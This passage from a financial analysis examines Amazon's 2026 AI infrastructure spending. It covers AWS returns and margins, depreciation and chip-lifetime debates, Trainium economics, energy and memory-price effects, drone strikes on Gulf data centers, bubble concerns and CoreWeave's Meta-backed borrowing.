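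The repayment schedule is comfortable too. At the end of 2025, the notes had an average of 14 years left until repayment, and only $16.3 billion of long-term debt was due before 2029. The notes had no financial covenants, which are conditions, such as a limit on total debt, that can let lenders demand early repayment if a company breaks them. Lenders could refuse Amazon new loans if its cash flow got worse, but they could not demand early repayment of the notes for that reason. Amazon also had $20 billion in unused bank credit lines.

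Amazon has such a profitable business that the plan puts it in little danger of running out of money, even if lenders refused to lend to it. The savings it held in June would cover the free cash flow deficit for the year to September almost three times over. It could also close that deficit by cutting capex by a fifth. At the third quarter's pace, the cut would have to be 44%. That would be far more disruptive, but AWS would still have all the data centers it had already built.

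Amazon's contracts with suppliers would not prevent such a cut. edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, also from the 2025 annual report, lists $84.8 billion of purchases that Amazon could not cancel and $96.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Only about $18 billion of the combined total was due in 2027, a small amount next to a yearly budget of over $200 billion, though Amazon has probably signed more contracts since.

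Amazon's contracts with customers are a bigger obstacle to stopping the buildout, even though Jassy cites them as protection against building too much. Amazon has promised large amounts of Trainium capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers have already reserved most of what it will install in 2027. It may also have to invest another $35 billion in OpenAI and, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026), up to $15 billion more in Anthropic.

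## What return the investment can earn

While spending grows this fast, free cash flow cannot show whether Amazon's new data centers are a good investment. That depends on how much the centers earn over their lives compared with what they cost. In April, Jassy said AI's margins and return on invested capital would be appealing. AWS's profits since then support that claim, but most of them probably still come from ordinary cloud computing. The return on AI depends heavily on how many years each chip brings in revenue and how much customers pay to use it.

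### Estimating AWS's return

The formula for return on invested capital (ROIC) is:

ROIC = operating income × (1 − tax rate) ÷ invested capital

For AWS, invested capital is mostly property and equipment, valued at cost minus the depreciation charged so far. A business with a high profit margin can still have a low ROIC if it needs a lot of capital for each dollar of sales. For example, an operating margin of 39% is about 31% after tax at the US federal rate of 21%. At that margin, AWS's ROIC would be about 15% if it needed $2 of capital for each dollar of yearly sales, and about 8% if it needed $4.

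Amazon reports AWS's sales and operating income every quarter, but its assets by segment only once a year. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* finds that only some of Amazon's quarterly accounts include AWS's depreciation. Amazon doesn't publish its profit on AI, the capital it uses for AI or AWS's return on invested capital, so outsiders have to estimate all three.

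Amazon reported that AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later. At a yearly rate, that is an increase of $25.6 billion, or about $20 billion after tax. Amazon's net capex over those twelve months was $210.7 billion. If AWS got 68% of it, as in 2025, and its depreciation was about $30 billion, its capital grew by about $113 billion. AWS as a whole then earned a return of roughly 18% on the added capital.

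The true figure could be higher, because much of that $113 billion was in unfinished buildings and equipment that wasn't yet running. AWS's capital grew by about $75 billion in 2025, which probably included much of the equipment behind the extra profit. Measured against that $75 billion, the return was about 27%.

Either figure would be a good return for almost any company, and both are far above the 5.4% average interest rate on the bonds Amazon sold in July. But neither measures the return on AI alone, because some of the extra profit came from ordinary cloud services and some from getting more out of equipment AWS already had. Both estimates also rely on Amazon's assumptions about how long its equipment will last.

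ROIC also depends on the age of the equipment. The invented equipment costs $100 and brings in $40 a year for five years. Depreciation is $20 a year, so the yearly profit before tax is $20. That is a 20% return on $100 of capital in the first year and a 100% return on the $20 still on the books in the fifth, although the equipment earns the same profit in both years. AWS has bought so much equipment recently that its equipment is unusually new, so its present ROIC probably understates the return the equipment will earn over its life, provided that the receipts hold up.

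### AWS's margins in 2026

AWS's operating margin reached 39.4% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 32.9% a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). That was more than 5.5 percentage points above analysts' expectations (S&P Global, 2026).

Part of the improvement came from an accounting gain rather than from selling cloud services. Accounting rules require Amazon to revalue some of its electricity contracts every quarter. Finance chief Brian Olsavsky said on Amazon's July earnings call that this reduced expenses by about $600 million, mainly at AWS, according to a transcript from the software company VectorShift. Without the gain, AWS's margin would have been about 38%.

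AWS's margin was 38.7% in the third quarter, slightly below the published second-quarter figure. If the second-quarter energy gain is left out, and the third quarter had no similar gain, the margin rose slightly. It was also about 4 percentage points higher than in the third quarter of 2025. So far, heavy spending on AI has not reduced the margin, although many analysts had expected it to.

Olsavsky credited efficiency, fuller use of existing capacity and control of fixed costs. He also warned that margins would fluctuate with the level of investment and the mix of AI and other services. AWS's margin has fallen before, from 35.4% in the first quarter of 2022 to 24.0% a year later, according to Hudson Labs.

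AWS's overall margin shows little about AI's margin, because AI was only about 15% of AWS's revenue in the second quarter. AWS earned about $16 billion, excluding the energy gain. AI's margin was therefore about 37% if AWS's other services had a margin of 38%, but only about 3% if they had a margin of 44%. An outsider cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

Jassy says that AI's margins are following the path of AWS's core business, slightly ahead of schedule. He was more confident in October, when, according to Millward, he said that they were "rapidly improving" and far above the core business's margins at a comparable stage, despite expensive memory chips and growing depreciation. These claims are encouraging but include no figures, and a margin can improve rapidly and still be low. Shareholders also can't check the comparison, because Amazon published no separate profit figures for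 AWS in its early years. Jassy's wording suggests that AI still earns less per dollar of sales than the core business does.

He also said in October that AWS owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods. He said a cloud provider that gets capacity from neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, has an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one that takes long leases on data centers. He didn't explain how he calculated this figure. The margin gap also exaggerates AWS's advantage in return on invested capital (ROIC), because a provider that rents its machines invests much less of its own capital. Even a 4% margin can produce a decent return if that investment is very small.

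### When depreciation reaches profit

Amazon starts depreciating a building or a server only when it is ready for use, which can be long after Amazon has paid for it. AWS's profit in 2026 therefore reflects only a small part of what Amazon spent that year.

Amazon's net capex was $75.9 billion in the third quarter. About $52 billion of that would be for AWS if its share was the same as in 2025. If 80% of the AWS portion went to chips and other equipment with a five-year life, that one quarter's spending will add about $2.1 billion to AWS's depreciation every quarter once everything is running. That is 12% of AWS's operating income in the third quarter.

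Despite this delay, today's margin reflects both the revenue and the depreciation from equipment already in use, because AWS starts recording both when it switches on a server. The risk is that later equipment will earn less. If AWS can't rent all of it out, or has to rent it at low prices, it will still record the full depreciation but bring in less revenue. In a transcript of the October 2025 earnings call, also from VectorShift, Amazon's managers cited depreciation from AI spending as a reason to expect AWS's margins to keep fluctuating.

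### How long the equipment has to earn

In his letter, Jassy gives useful lives of more than 30 years for data centers and five to six years for chips, servers and networking equipment. The shorter life matters more because equipment makes up most of the cost.

The equipment in the invented example earns for five years, which gives an internal rate of return of 28.6%. A sixth year would raise the return only to 32.7%, because the extra receipts arrive late. If the equipment earned for only three years, the return would fall to 9.7%.

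Jassy gave more detail in July. According to Statement Dog, he said that servers and networking equipment take "a little less than three years to breakeven" on average, and that customers now sign contracts of at least five years for most AI capacity. The remaining two to three years would produce a lot of free cash flow. A data center that lasts 30 years could hold five or six generations of servers, and later generations would earn more because AWS would not have to pay for the building again.

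These figures let us estimate the return he has in mind. If servers break even after 2.9 years and earn the same amount every year, each $100 spent on them brings in about $34.50 a year. The last column of this table also includes the cost of the data center itself, based on the assumptions that buildings and power make up 20% of the initial cost, that AWS pays for them two years early, and that it replaces the servers on the same terms for 30 years.

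| Servers earn for | Invented example, $40 a year | Jassy's break-even, servers alone | Jassy's break-even, whole data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9.7% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 28.6% | 21.4% | 14.7% |
| 6 years | 32.7% | 25.8% | 17.6% |

On these assumptions, AWS would earn about 15% a year before tax if its servers last five years, which is an appealing return, though lower than the figure for servers alone. If they last three years, it would earn almost nothing. The plan therefore depends on AI chips continuing to earn money well after they have recovered their cost, though they don't have to last unusually long.

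Jassy did not say exactly what he counts in the break-even calculation. If he leaves out electricity, staff, tax or interest, the real return is lower. He gave an average for all servers and networking equipment, so AI chips might take longer than three years to break even and ordinary servers less. Five-year contracts for AI capacity are also too recent for any to have run its full term.

Later generations of servers may also be less profitable than Jassy suggests. He said AWS can use a data center for more than 30 years without spending the start-up capital again. But Amazon expects heavy equipment to last only ten to thirteen years. If that includes the generators and cooling systems in its data centers, AWS will have to replace them at least twice in 30 years. Newer AI servers may also need more power and cooling than an old building can supply.

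Amazon does have some protection against building too much. It orders servers only a few months before it needs them, and Jassy said it wouldn't buy them if the demand weren't there. If demand fell, AWS could leave a new building empty and lose the use of only a fifth of what it had planned to invest there. This helps only if AWS sees the slump coming before it installs the servers.

### The dispute over chip lifetimes

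In January 2024, Amazon lengthened its estimate of how long its servers last from five years to six, which cut the yearly depreciation on a new server by a sixth. A year later, it went back to five years for some of its servers and networking equipment, citing "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning.

Critics think that five or six years is still too long for AI chips. The best known is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025, he argued on X that the hyperscalers were inflating their profits by spreading the cost of Nvidia chips over a longer period than the chips' product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

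Depreciating equipment over three years instead of five could substantially reduce AWS's operating income. If equipment made up 80% of the property and equipment AWS added in 2025, it came to about $77 billion. Depreciation would be $15.4 billion a year over five years, or $25.7 billion a year over three. The difference of $10.3 billion equals 40% of the rise in AWS's yearly operating income between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. This is an upper limit, because some of the equipment was for ordinary cloud computing, where a life of five or six years is much less controversial.

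The accounting problem would eventually correct itself if spending leveled off. Suppose a company buys $100 of equipment every year and charges a full year's depreciation from the start. Its annual depreciation reaches $100 in the third year if the equipment has a three-year life, but is $60 that year and reaches $100 in the fifth if the life is five years. The choice of useful life matters most while spending is growing, as Amazon's is.

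Changing how AWS depreciates a chip would not change how much cash the chip brings in. If AWS spread the cost over three years but rented the chip out for six, its early profits would look too low and its later ones too high. Burry's criticism is relevant to Jassy's argument only if the chips stop earning early.

Older Nvidia chips can remain useful after new ones come out. Nvidia responded to the criticism in a memo to analysts, saying that customers still made heavy use of its A100 chips, which it launched in 2020. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this view, but the point is reasonable. A company that answers simple customer questions with a small AI model may not need the fastest chip.

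AWS also has some evidence of its own that older chips still earn well. Jassy said in October that short-term capacity on older Trainium chips was selling for more than in the first half of the year. The backlog for the previous generation of Graviton had doubled in a quarter, even though a newer version was available. But this evidence comes from a time when customers could not get enough of any chip, and the older Trainium chips were only a few years old.

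Rental prices for Nvidia servers have moved in both directions. AWS cut its prices for several types by up to 45% in June 2025, then raised the price of some short-term reservations by about 15% in January 2026. A high price during a shortage is therefore poor evidence of what a chip will earn in its fifth year.

Falling prices can reduce the return almost as much as a short equipment life. If the hypothetical equipment runs for all five years but its receipts drop by 20% each year, from $40 in the first to about $16 in the last, the internal rate of return falls from 28.6% to about 13%. Burry's critics could therefore be right that old chips stay busy, and investors could still earn less than half the return they expected.

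Long contracts are the best answer to this problem. Jassy said in July that a customer who signs an agreement pays the agreed prices for its whole term. If the market price of computing collapses in the third year of a five-year contract, AWS keeps its revenue and the customer bears the loss. This protection works only while the customer can pay, and the largest customers are AI labs whose income would probably fall too. Still, AWS is much less exposed to falling rental prices than a company that rents its chips by the hour.

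### How Trainium saves money

Amazon can also raise its return by paying less for chips. When AWS buys from Nvidia, the price covers the cost of making the chip, Nvidia's research and a large profit. In recent years, Nvidia has usually kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct cost of its products. Amazon designs its Trainium chips itself and pays other companies to manufacture them, so it avoids much of that markup.

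Amazon still has to pay its own chip designers and write the software that makes Trainium usable, and Nvidia can spread such costs over many more customers. Designing a chip costs about the same whether Amazon makes a thousand or a million, so the design cost per chip falls as volume grows. This is presumably why Jassy says Trainium will save "tens of billions" of dollars of capex a year only "at scale".

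The claim is plausible, but it would require Trainium to replace a very large volume of GPU purchases. Jassy says Trainium2 gave customers about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, which means the same work cost them about 23% less. If Amazon's own costs were also 23% lower, it would have to replace $87 billion of GPU purchases a year to save $20 billion. AWS would spend about $109 billion on equipment of all kinds if that equipment made up a similar share of the original $200 billion plan as it did of spending in 2025. If Trainium cost Amazon half as much as the GPUs it replaced, replacing $40 billion of GPU purchases would be enough. Amazon doesn't disclose the actual cost difference.

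Jassy also claims that running inference on Trainium will earn an operating margin "several hundred basis points" higher than running it on other companies' chips. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this means at least about 3 percentage points. The advantage doesn't apply to AWS as a whole.

The capex and margin claims largely describe the same saving. If Amazon spends $20 billion less on chips in a year, its cash flow improves by $20 billion that year, and its depreciation falls by $4 billion a year for five years. If it saves the same amount every year, depreciation is eventually $20 billion a year lower. This would be almost 6% of the $344 billion in AWS sales that Jassy's growth forecast implies for 2028. The two claims are therefore consistent in size, but adding them together would count most of the benefit twice.

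Amazon also has to share the saving with its customers. According to 鲍, Amazon said that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using its chips. Passing on savings may be the right strategy, since AWS needs to give customers a reason to leave Nvidia, but the savings passed on in lower prices don't raise AWS's margin, so Trainium contributes less to ROIC than the full difference in cost.

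### The $20 billion and $50 billion figures

Amazon reported a revenue run rate for its chips business of over $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and over $25 billion in the second. The business includes Graviton, Trainium and Nitro (the networking hardware in AWS's servers). In February, Amazon gave a run rate of just over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton alone, so part of the jump to $20 billion probably came from adding Nitro.

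Amazon earns this $20 billion by renting out virtual servers through its EC2 service, not by selling chips. The money is part of AWS's revenue, not an extra source of income on top of it. The figure isn't comparable to Nvidia's sales because a customer who rents a Trainium server pays for its memory, electricity, building and support as well as the chip.

Jassy's figure of about $50 billion for a separate company selling this year's chips is higher largely because of timing. A seller records a chip's full price at once, whereas AWS collects rent on it for years. When production is growing fast, a year's output can sell for much more than a year's rent from the smaller number of chips already in use.

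The estimate is reasonable as a measure of size, but it depends on a price that Amazon would have to invent. A higher price would make the chips business look more profitable and AWS less profitable, without changing Amazon's total profit. Amazon's consolidated accounts would also exclude internal sales, because they count only revenue from outside customers.

The $50 billion figure gives some indication of how much Trainium saves, but the saving can't be calculated from it because Jassy doesn't say what the chips cost to produce. If, for example, they cost Amazon $30 billion and an independent supplier could charge $50 billion for them, Amazon would be avoiding $20 billion of capex a year.

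### Testing the price-performance claims

Jassy writes that Trainium3 has 30% to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2. Combined with Trainium2's 30% advantage over GPUs, this would make Trainium3 about 70% to 80% better than the GPUs Trainium2 was compared with. Nvidia has improved its chips too, so Trainium3's advantage over Nvidia's current chips may be much smaller.

AWS also sets the rental prices of both its Trainium and Nvidia servers, so it could improve Trainium's relative price-performance by charging more for the Nvidia ones. There is no sign that AWS has done this on purpose. But the advantage a customer sees depends partly on AWS's pricing, so it doesn't show how much cheaper Trainium is for Amazon.

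Jassy cites no outside tests in the letter, and the independent evidence is thin and partly unfavorable. Business Insider reported in November 2025, citing an internal Amazon document, that the AI company Cohere had found the first two versions of Trainium weaker than Nvidia's H100. This is one customer's experience with older chips, and results vary a lot with the AI model and how well engineers have adapted the software. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every customer would get a 30% advantage.

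The volume of Trainium orders is stronger evidence. Jassy writes that AWS has largely sold out of Trainium2 and customers have reserved nearly all of Trainium3. In October, he said revenue commitments for Trainium had grown more than twentyfold in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI employ some of the best engineers in the field and would lose a great deal by choosing a poor chip for several gigawatts of capacity.

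But Amazon has invested billions in both labs, and both were short of computing when they signed. They can also afford to adapt their software to an unfamiliar chip, while for a smaller customer the work may cost more than it saves. According to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 call, only a small number of very large customers were using Trainium at large scale, with wider availability due to come with Trainium3. Bedrock runs most of its work on Trainium, which saves Amazon money. But AWS usually chooses the chip there and the customer just pays for the answers, so Bedrock's use of Trainium doesn't show that customers prefer it.

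Amazon is trying to attract a wider range of customers to Trainium. In October, Jassy said Amazon had released software that lets developers run programs written with PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building AI models, on Trainium without rewriting them. If the software works as well as he says, it would remove one of the main reasons to stay with Nvidia and make Trainium equipment easier to rent to someone else if a large lab left.

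A broader market would also make the five-year life of a Trainium server more believable. New users can take on old Nvidia chips because so many companies already have software for them. AWS has to create a second-hand market for Trainium on its own, although it can use older chips for Bedrock if no one wants to rent them directly.

### Selling Trainium outside AWS

In April, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies. By July, Amazon was discussing such sales with customers. In October, he said they would begin at the end of 2027.

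In July, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked how the ROIC on selling Trainium chips to outside customers would compare with that of AWS's usual business. Jassy talked about the demand for Trainium but did not compare the returns. The answer depends on what limits AWS's growth. If AWS is short of chips, every Trainium chip it sells is one it can't rent out for five years. If it is short of power and buildings, it could sell chips it has nowhere to install, and those sales would add to its profit.

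Selling chips would also require much less of Amazon's capital. The buyer would pay for the chip up front and supply the building and electricity, so Amazon would get its money back quickly and its return wouldn't depend on the chip's value in year five. But Amazon would give up years of rent and the revenue from storage, databases and other services that AWS sells to customers in its own data centers. Outside sales could therefore have a higher ROIC than renting but bring in less total profit per chip.

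Selling Trainium systems outside AWS would also test Jassy's claims better than anything in the letter does. Buyers could compare Amazon's price with Nvidia's and run both companies' systems in the same data center. Amazon would have to set a real price for chips that it has so far valued only hypothetically.

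## Energy prices, memory prices and the rising cost of the plan

The return on Amazon's data centers also depends on what they cost to build and run, and some of those costs rose sharply in 2026. In the spring, investors worried about energy costs because of the war with Iran, but Amazon eventually raised its budget because of the cost of memory chips.

The war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which retaliated with missile and drone attacks around the Persian Gulf. From early March, the conflict disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Oil rose to around $100 a barrel or more. News of a two-week ceasefire came on April 7, and share prices jumped.

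In the letter that Amazon (2026) published two days later, Jassy lists "geopolitical and military conflict" alongside AI and robotics among the biggest inflections of our lifetime. But none of his six claims about AI deals with energy prices. Semafor reported the same day that the energy shock was testing Big Tech's spending.

### From oil prices to Amazon's costs

Expensive oil has a limited effect on American data centers because oil generates very little of the country's electricity. Natural gas matters much more, but the United States produces its own, and its export terminals can ship only a limited amount abroad. Countries that import their gas by sea are more exposed to rises in global energy prices.

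Even a large rise in electricity prices would add little to costs compared with the other sums involved. A gigawatt of capacity running all year uses about $700 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 30% price increase would add $210 million, or about 3% of the $6.25 billion a year that OpenAI's expanded contract brings in per gigawatt.

Amazon also seems to have fixed some of its electricity costs in advance. A contract to buy power at a fixed price becomes more valuable when market prices rise, so the $600 million gain on electricity contracts in the second quarter probably means that Amazon had locked in prices below those traders later expected. Finance chief Brian Olsavsky didn't say why the contracts' value had changed.

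Getting enough power is a bigger problem than paying for it. Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, attended CERAWeek, an energy conference in Houston, in March. *CERAWeek 2026* (Otto, 2026) reports that speakers there repeatedly said the United States had invested too little in energy infrastructure, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described local worries about data centers' use of electricity and water. D'Innocenzio reports that in October Amazon promised to invest more than $1 billion over five years in the communities around its data centers. That is about $200 million a year, or 0.1% of its capital budget.

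Fuel prices affect Amazon's stores more directly than AWS. On the July call, Olsavsky said the conflict and a shortage of drivers had raised transportation costs. Amazon recovered part of the increase through a fuel and logistics surcharge, introduced in April, on merchants who use its warehouses and delivery network. According to VectorShift's transcript, the North America segment still had an operating margin of 7.9% in the second quarter, or about 7.3% without a one-time tariff refund. Its margin for 2025 was 6.9%.

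Higher energy prices can also raise the cost of borrowing, because they add to inflation and central banks tend to respond by raising interest rates. Amazon paid 0.65 percentage points more on ten-year notes in July 2026 than in November 2025, though the war is only one possible reason for the increase. The same increase on all $25 billion of the July bonds would cost about $160 million a year.

The most serious indirect risk was that a recession would lead customers to cut their spending. AWS showed no sign of this, and its growth accelerated through September. Amazon's advertising growth fell from 26% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, but part of that slowdown probably came from the shift in Prime Day, so it is weak evidence that energy prices were hurting consumers.

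### Drone strikes on AWS data centers

The war damaged AWS facilities. On March 1, AWS reported that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates, "creating sparks and fire", according to 404 Media. The fire department cut the power while it fought the blaze. The next day, AWS said drones were the cause. They had directly struck two sites in the UAE, and another strike near a site in Bahrain had damaged it too, according to the AWS notice reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

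AWS said that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and that putting out the fires caused water damage (Fortune, 2026). It expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month, but AWS did not specify the location or any damage (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026).

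On September 15, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE availability zones, or only in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into these zones, which are groups of one or more data centers with their own power supply, so that one zone can fail without stopping the others. The Bahrain damage covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A customer in Bahrain could therefore have lost data even after following the usual advice to spread it across zones.

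In a notice quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS said most customers had restored their systems in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. This probably preserved much of AWS's revenue from those customers, but they then took up capacity elsewhere during a shortage. AWS is replacing the damaged infrastructure. Haranas also reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, so the sites may remain targets in any future conflict.

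Replacing the sites hit by the strikes would probably cost little compared with the whole plan. Amazon doesn't disclose the size of the sites, but at $25 billion per gigawatt, replacing 100 megawatts would cost $2.5 billion, about 1% of the 2026 budget. The strikes matter more for Jassy's claim that a data center earns money for over 30 years. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, and the strikes stopped some of those buildings from earning money after seven years or less, regardless of demand for computing.

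### Otto's warning and Allianz's opposing case

Swift (2026) interviewed Otto for *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test*, which Reuters published on March 31. Before the war, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had planned to spend about $635 billion in 2026, up from $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019. Otto warned that persistently high oil prices could force them to revise those plans in the first or second quarter, which could cause a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets".

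She reasoned that share prices depended on AI spending, while forecasts of company profits did not yet fully reflect the energy shock. If energy stayed expensive, consumers and businesses would suffer and the four companies might delay some of their projects. Their planned $252 billion increase was a large part of the growth investors expected from Nvidia and other suppliers, so a cut would have hurt many companies besides those four. In her own note, Otto suggested that the companies might push some spending into 2027 and 2028, and that fear of this could explain the weakness in Nvidia's shares.

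Otto also saw a risk to the supply of chips. Asian chip factories depend heavily on energy that comes through the Strait of Hormuz, and the blockages had affected supplies of helium, which the factories use in manufacturing. A shortage could make a company miss its spending target even if it still wanted to buy the equipment.

The insurer Allianz had been more optimistic a few days earlier. Its *AI capex cycle* (2026) calls AI spending "war-proof for now". Allianz accepts that energy shocks have often hurt technology investment by raising inflation and interest rates. But it argues that the hyperscalers' market power and cash reserves make them less sensitive to such shocks, and that chipmakers give AI orders priority when supplies are short. It expected energy prices to change where the money went more than how much companies spent. It estimated hyperscaler capex at about $575 billion, less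 than S&P did, so the two firms were probably not counting quite the same spending.

The main disagreement is about how easily the hyperscalers could postpone their projects. Allianz's point about cash reserves is only partly right for Amazon, which was borrowing heavily to avoid drawing on them. But Amazon had promised capacity to customers, which gave it a strong reason to keep building even if borrowing became more expensive.

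### Why memory added $20 billion

In July, Jassy raised the 2026 estimate from about $200 billion to about $220 billion and attributed the increase to the higher cost of memory. He also mentioned inflated prices for hard drives and for solid-state drives, which store data on memory chips.

The AI boom is the most likely cause of the shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. A gigabyte of it takes roughly three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. When manufacturers switch production to it, they make less of the ordinary memory that all servers, laptops and phones need. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's memory, and a new factory takes years to build.

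The war may have made the shortage worse, but it probably didn't start it. Allianz reports that chip costs rose about 50% in the first quarter of 2026, and the war began two thirds of the way through that quarter. Amazon and its rivals were raising the price of memory for one another by all expanding at once.

When prices rise, a company pays more for the same machines. Suppose it plans to buy 1,000 servers for $100,000 each, including $20,000 of memory. If memory doubles in price, each server costs $120,000, and all 1,000 cost $120 million instead of $100 million.

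Something close to this seems to have happened at Amazon. The extra $20 billion adds 18% to the earlier estimate of $109 billion for AWS's equipment under the original plan. *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* (Fierce Network, 2026) and *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) both report that Amazon kept its target of doubling power capacity by the end of 2027. The increase is therefore poor evidence that Amazon had become more ambitious, although it chose not to stay within $200 billion by buying fewer servers.

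Higher equipment costs can substantially reduce the return. Jassy's break-even figure implied a return of 21.4% a year on servers that earn for five years. If the servers cost 18% more and bring in the same revenue, they take almost three and a half years to break even, and the return falls to about 14%. Jassy may have already included the higher memory prices in his break-even figure, since he gave it on the same call. In that case, the return would have been higher than 21.4% without the shortage.

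AWS could avoid this loss on new agreements by charging customers more, but prices in signed ones are fixed. When Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked in July whether long contracts kept returns stable as costs rose, Jassy did not say. If AWS signed a contract before memory prices rose and hasn't yet bought the servers for it, AWS has to absorb the increase. Long contracts therefore expose AWS to rising equipment prices, although they also protect it if the price of computing falls. This could be a significant problem for the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, because AWS will install much of that capacity after 2026 and Amazon doesn't disclose whether the prices can change.

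### How the forecast of cuts turned out

Amazon did not cut its spending in the period Otto named. Its net capex was $96.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 73% more than a year earlier. In October, it kept its estimate for the year at about $220 billion and said spending would rise significantly in 2027. The four companies' expected total for 2026 did not fall either. Herrera reported in October that it was more than $700 billion, although that figure may not cover exactly the same items as S&P's $635 billion. In August, Sapariya and colleagues, who work for the same firm as Otto, wrote that Amazon's results had strengthened the investment case for its cloud business, despite the rising cost.

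Otto had only said that cuts were possible if oil prices stayed high, and the ceasefire came a week after her interview, so it isn't known what a full year of oil at $100 would have done. But fuel was still raising Amazon's costs in the second quarter, and demand for AWS grew faster anyway. Otto seems to have overestimated how much an oil shock would affect companies whose largest expense is equipment and whose customers were already competing for capacity.

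Allianz was closer to the outcome and also identified the more important cost, chip prices. It warned that another 50% rise in those prices could delay projects and lead companies to lease more of their equipment. Amazon paid the higher price for memory and kept to its construction schedule.

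## Bubble worries and Meta's CoreWeave deal

The four hyperscalers kept building despite the energy shock, but companies also keep building during bubbles. In Amazon's April letter, Jassy denied that there was a bubble, "at least for Amazon". People use "bubble" to describe at least three different problems, and his evidence mostly addresses one.

### Shares, capacity and debt

In a share bubble, shares cost more than the companies' future profits can justify. Investors can then lose money even if the technology succeeds. Suppose a share costs 50 times the company's yearly profit per share. If profit doubles but investors will then pay only 20 times profit, the share loses a fifth of its value. Amazon's own shares lost over 90% of their value between December 1999 and the autumn of 2001, while the company's yearly sales rose from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion.

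In a capacity bubble, companies build more capacity than they can sell at prices that cover its cost. Even a full data center can lose money if rents are low enough.

In a debt bubble, borrowers can repay their loans only if they keep growing. This kind of bubble can burst even if demand doesn't fall, because a company that needs next year's new contracts to refinance this year's loans is in trouble as soon as growth slows.

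Jassy's evidence of sold-out chips, unserved demand and customer commitments is about capacity. He doesn't discuss whether AI shares are too expensive or whether other companies have borrowed too much.

Amazon could do well even if the industry overbuilds. Customers with five-year contracts would still owe AWS the agreed prices, and heavily indebted suppliers would probably fail first, letting AWS take over their customers or buy their equipment cheaply. It could also do badly if the industry builds the right amount, for example if Trainium4 disappoints the AI labs or AWS fixed its prices before its costs rose.

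### What Meta is renting

On the day of Jassy's letter, Meta and CoreWeave announced a $21 billion agreement. Semafor reported the letter and the deal together as signs that American tech companies were committing further to AI despite worries about a bubble. CoreWeave, a New Jersey neocloud that rents out AI chips, was founded in 2017 and went public in March 2025.

CoreWeave (2026) announced that it would provide Meta with dedicated capacity at several sites through December 2032, mainly for inference. Some of the capacity will use early systems built on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI chips.

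CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, shows that the companies had signed the order on March 31. The $21 billion covers new capacity through December 20, 2032. It also covers additional capacity, through April 10, 2032, that Meta already had an option to rent under an earlier order. CoreWeave doesn't give separate amounts for the two. Meta owes the money only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available. Either company can end the agreement "for cause", which usually means a serious breach by the other.

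The order falls under a December 2023 master agreement that sets the general terms between the two companies. *Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal* (Singh, 2026) reports that Meta placed a similar order worth $14.2 billion in September 2025. StorageNewsletter values the two orders together at about $35.2 billion.

The new order averages about $3.1 billion a year, around 2% of what Meta expects to spend on capex in 2026. It is much more important to CoreWeave, whose 2026 revenue will be about $13 billion.

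### How CoreWeave borrows

CoreWeave pays for most of its equipment with borrowed money, and it uses its customers' contracts to get better terms. On March 31, the day Meta signed the new order, CoreWeave announced a loan of up to $8.5 billion, which it can draw in stages as it buys equipment. The borrower is a subsidiary, and its chips and customer contract secure the loan. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take those assets but cannot claim money from the rest of CoreWeave.

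Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the loan. Meta's September order is smaller than that, so the loan probably also relies on some of the capacity Meta ordered later. If CoreWeave delivers, Meta's payments would cover the loan more than twice over, before running costs.

Meta's promise makes borrowing much cheaper for CoreWeave. The fixed-rate part of the loan costs about 5.9% a year. In April, CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of senior notes at 9.75%, and their repayment depends on its own ability to pay. The gap of almost 4 percentage points roughly measures how much more lenders trusted Meta than CoreWeave.

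A $2.6 billion loan in August was riskier. It lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Kirkland (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave. Earlier loans of this type had contracts that lasted until the debt was due. Kirkland treats the change as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand, but it also means that repayment depends on customers who have not yet signed up.

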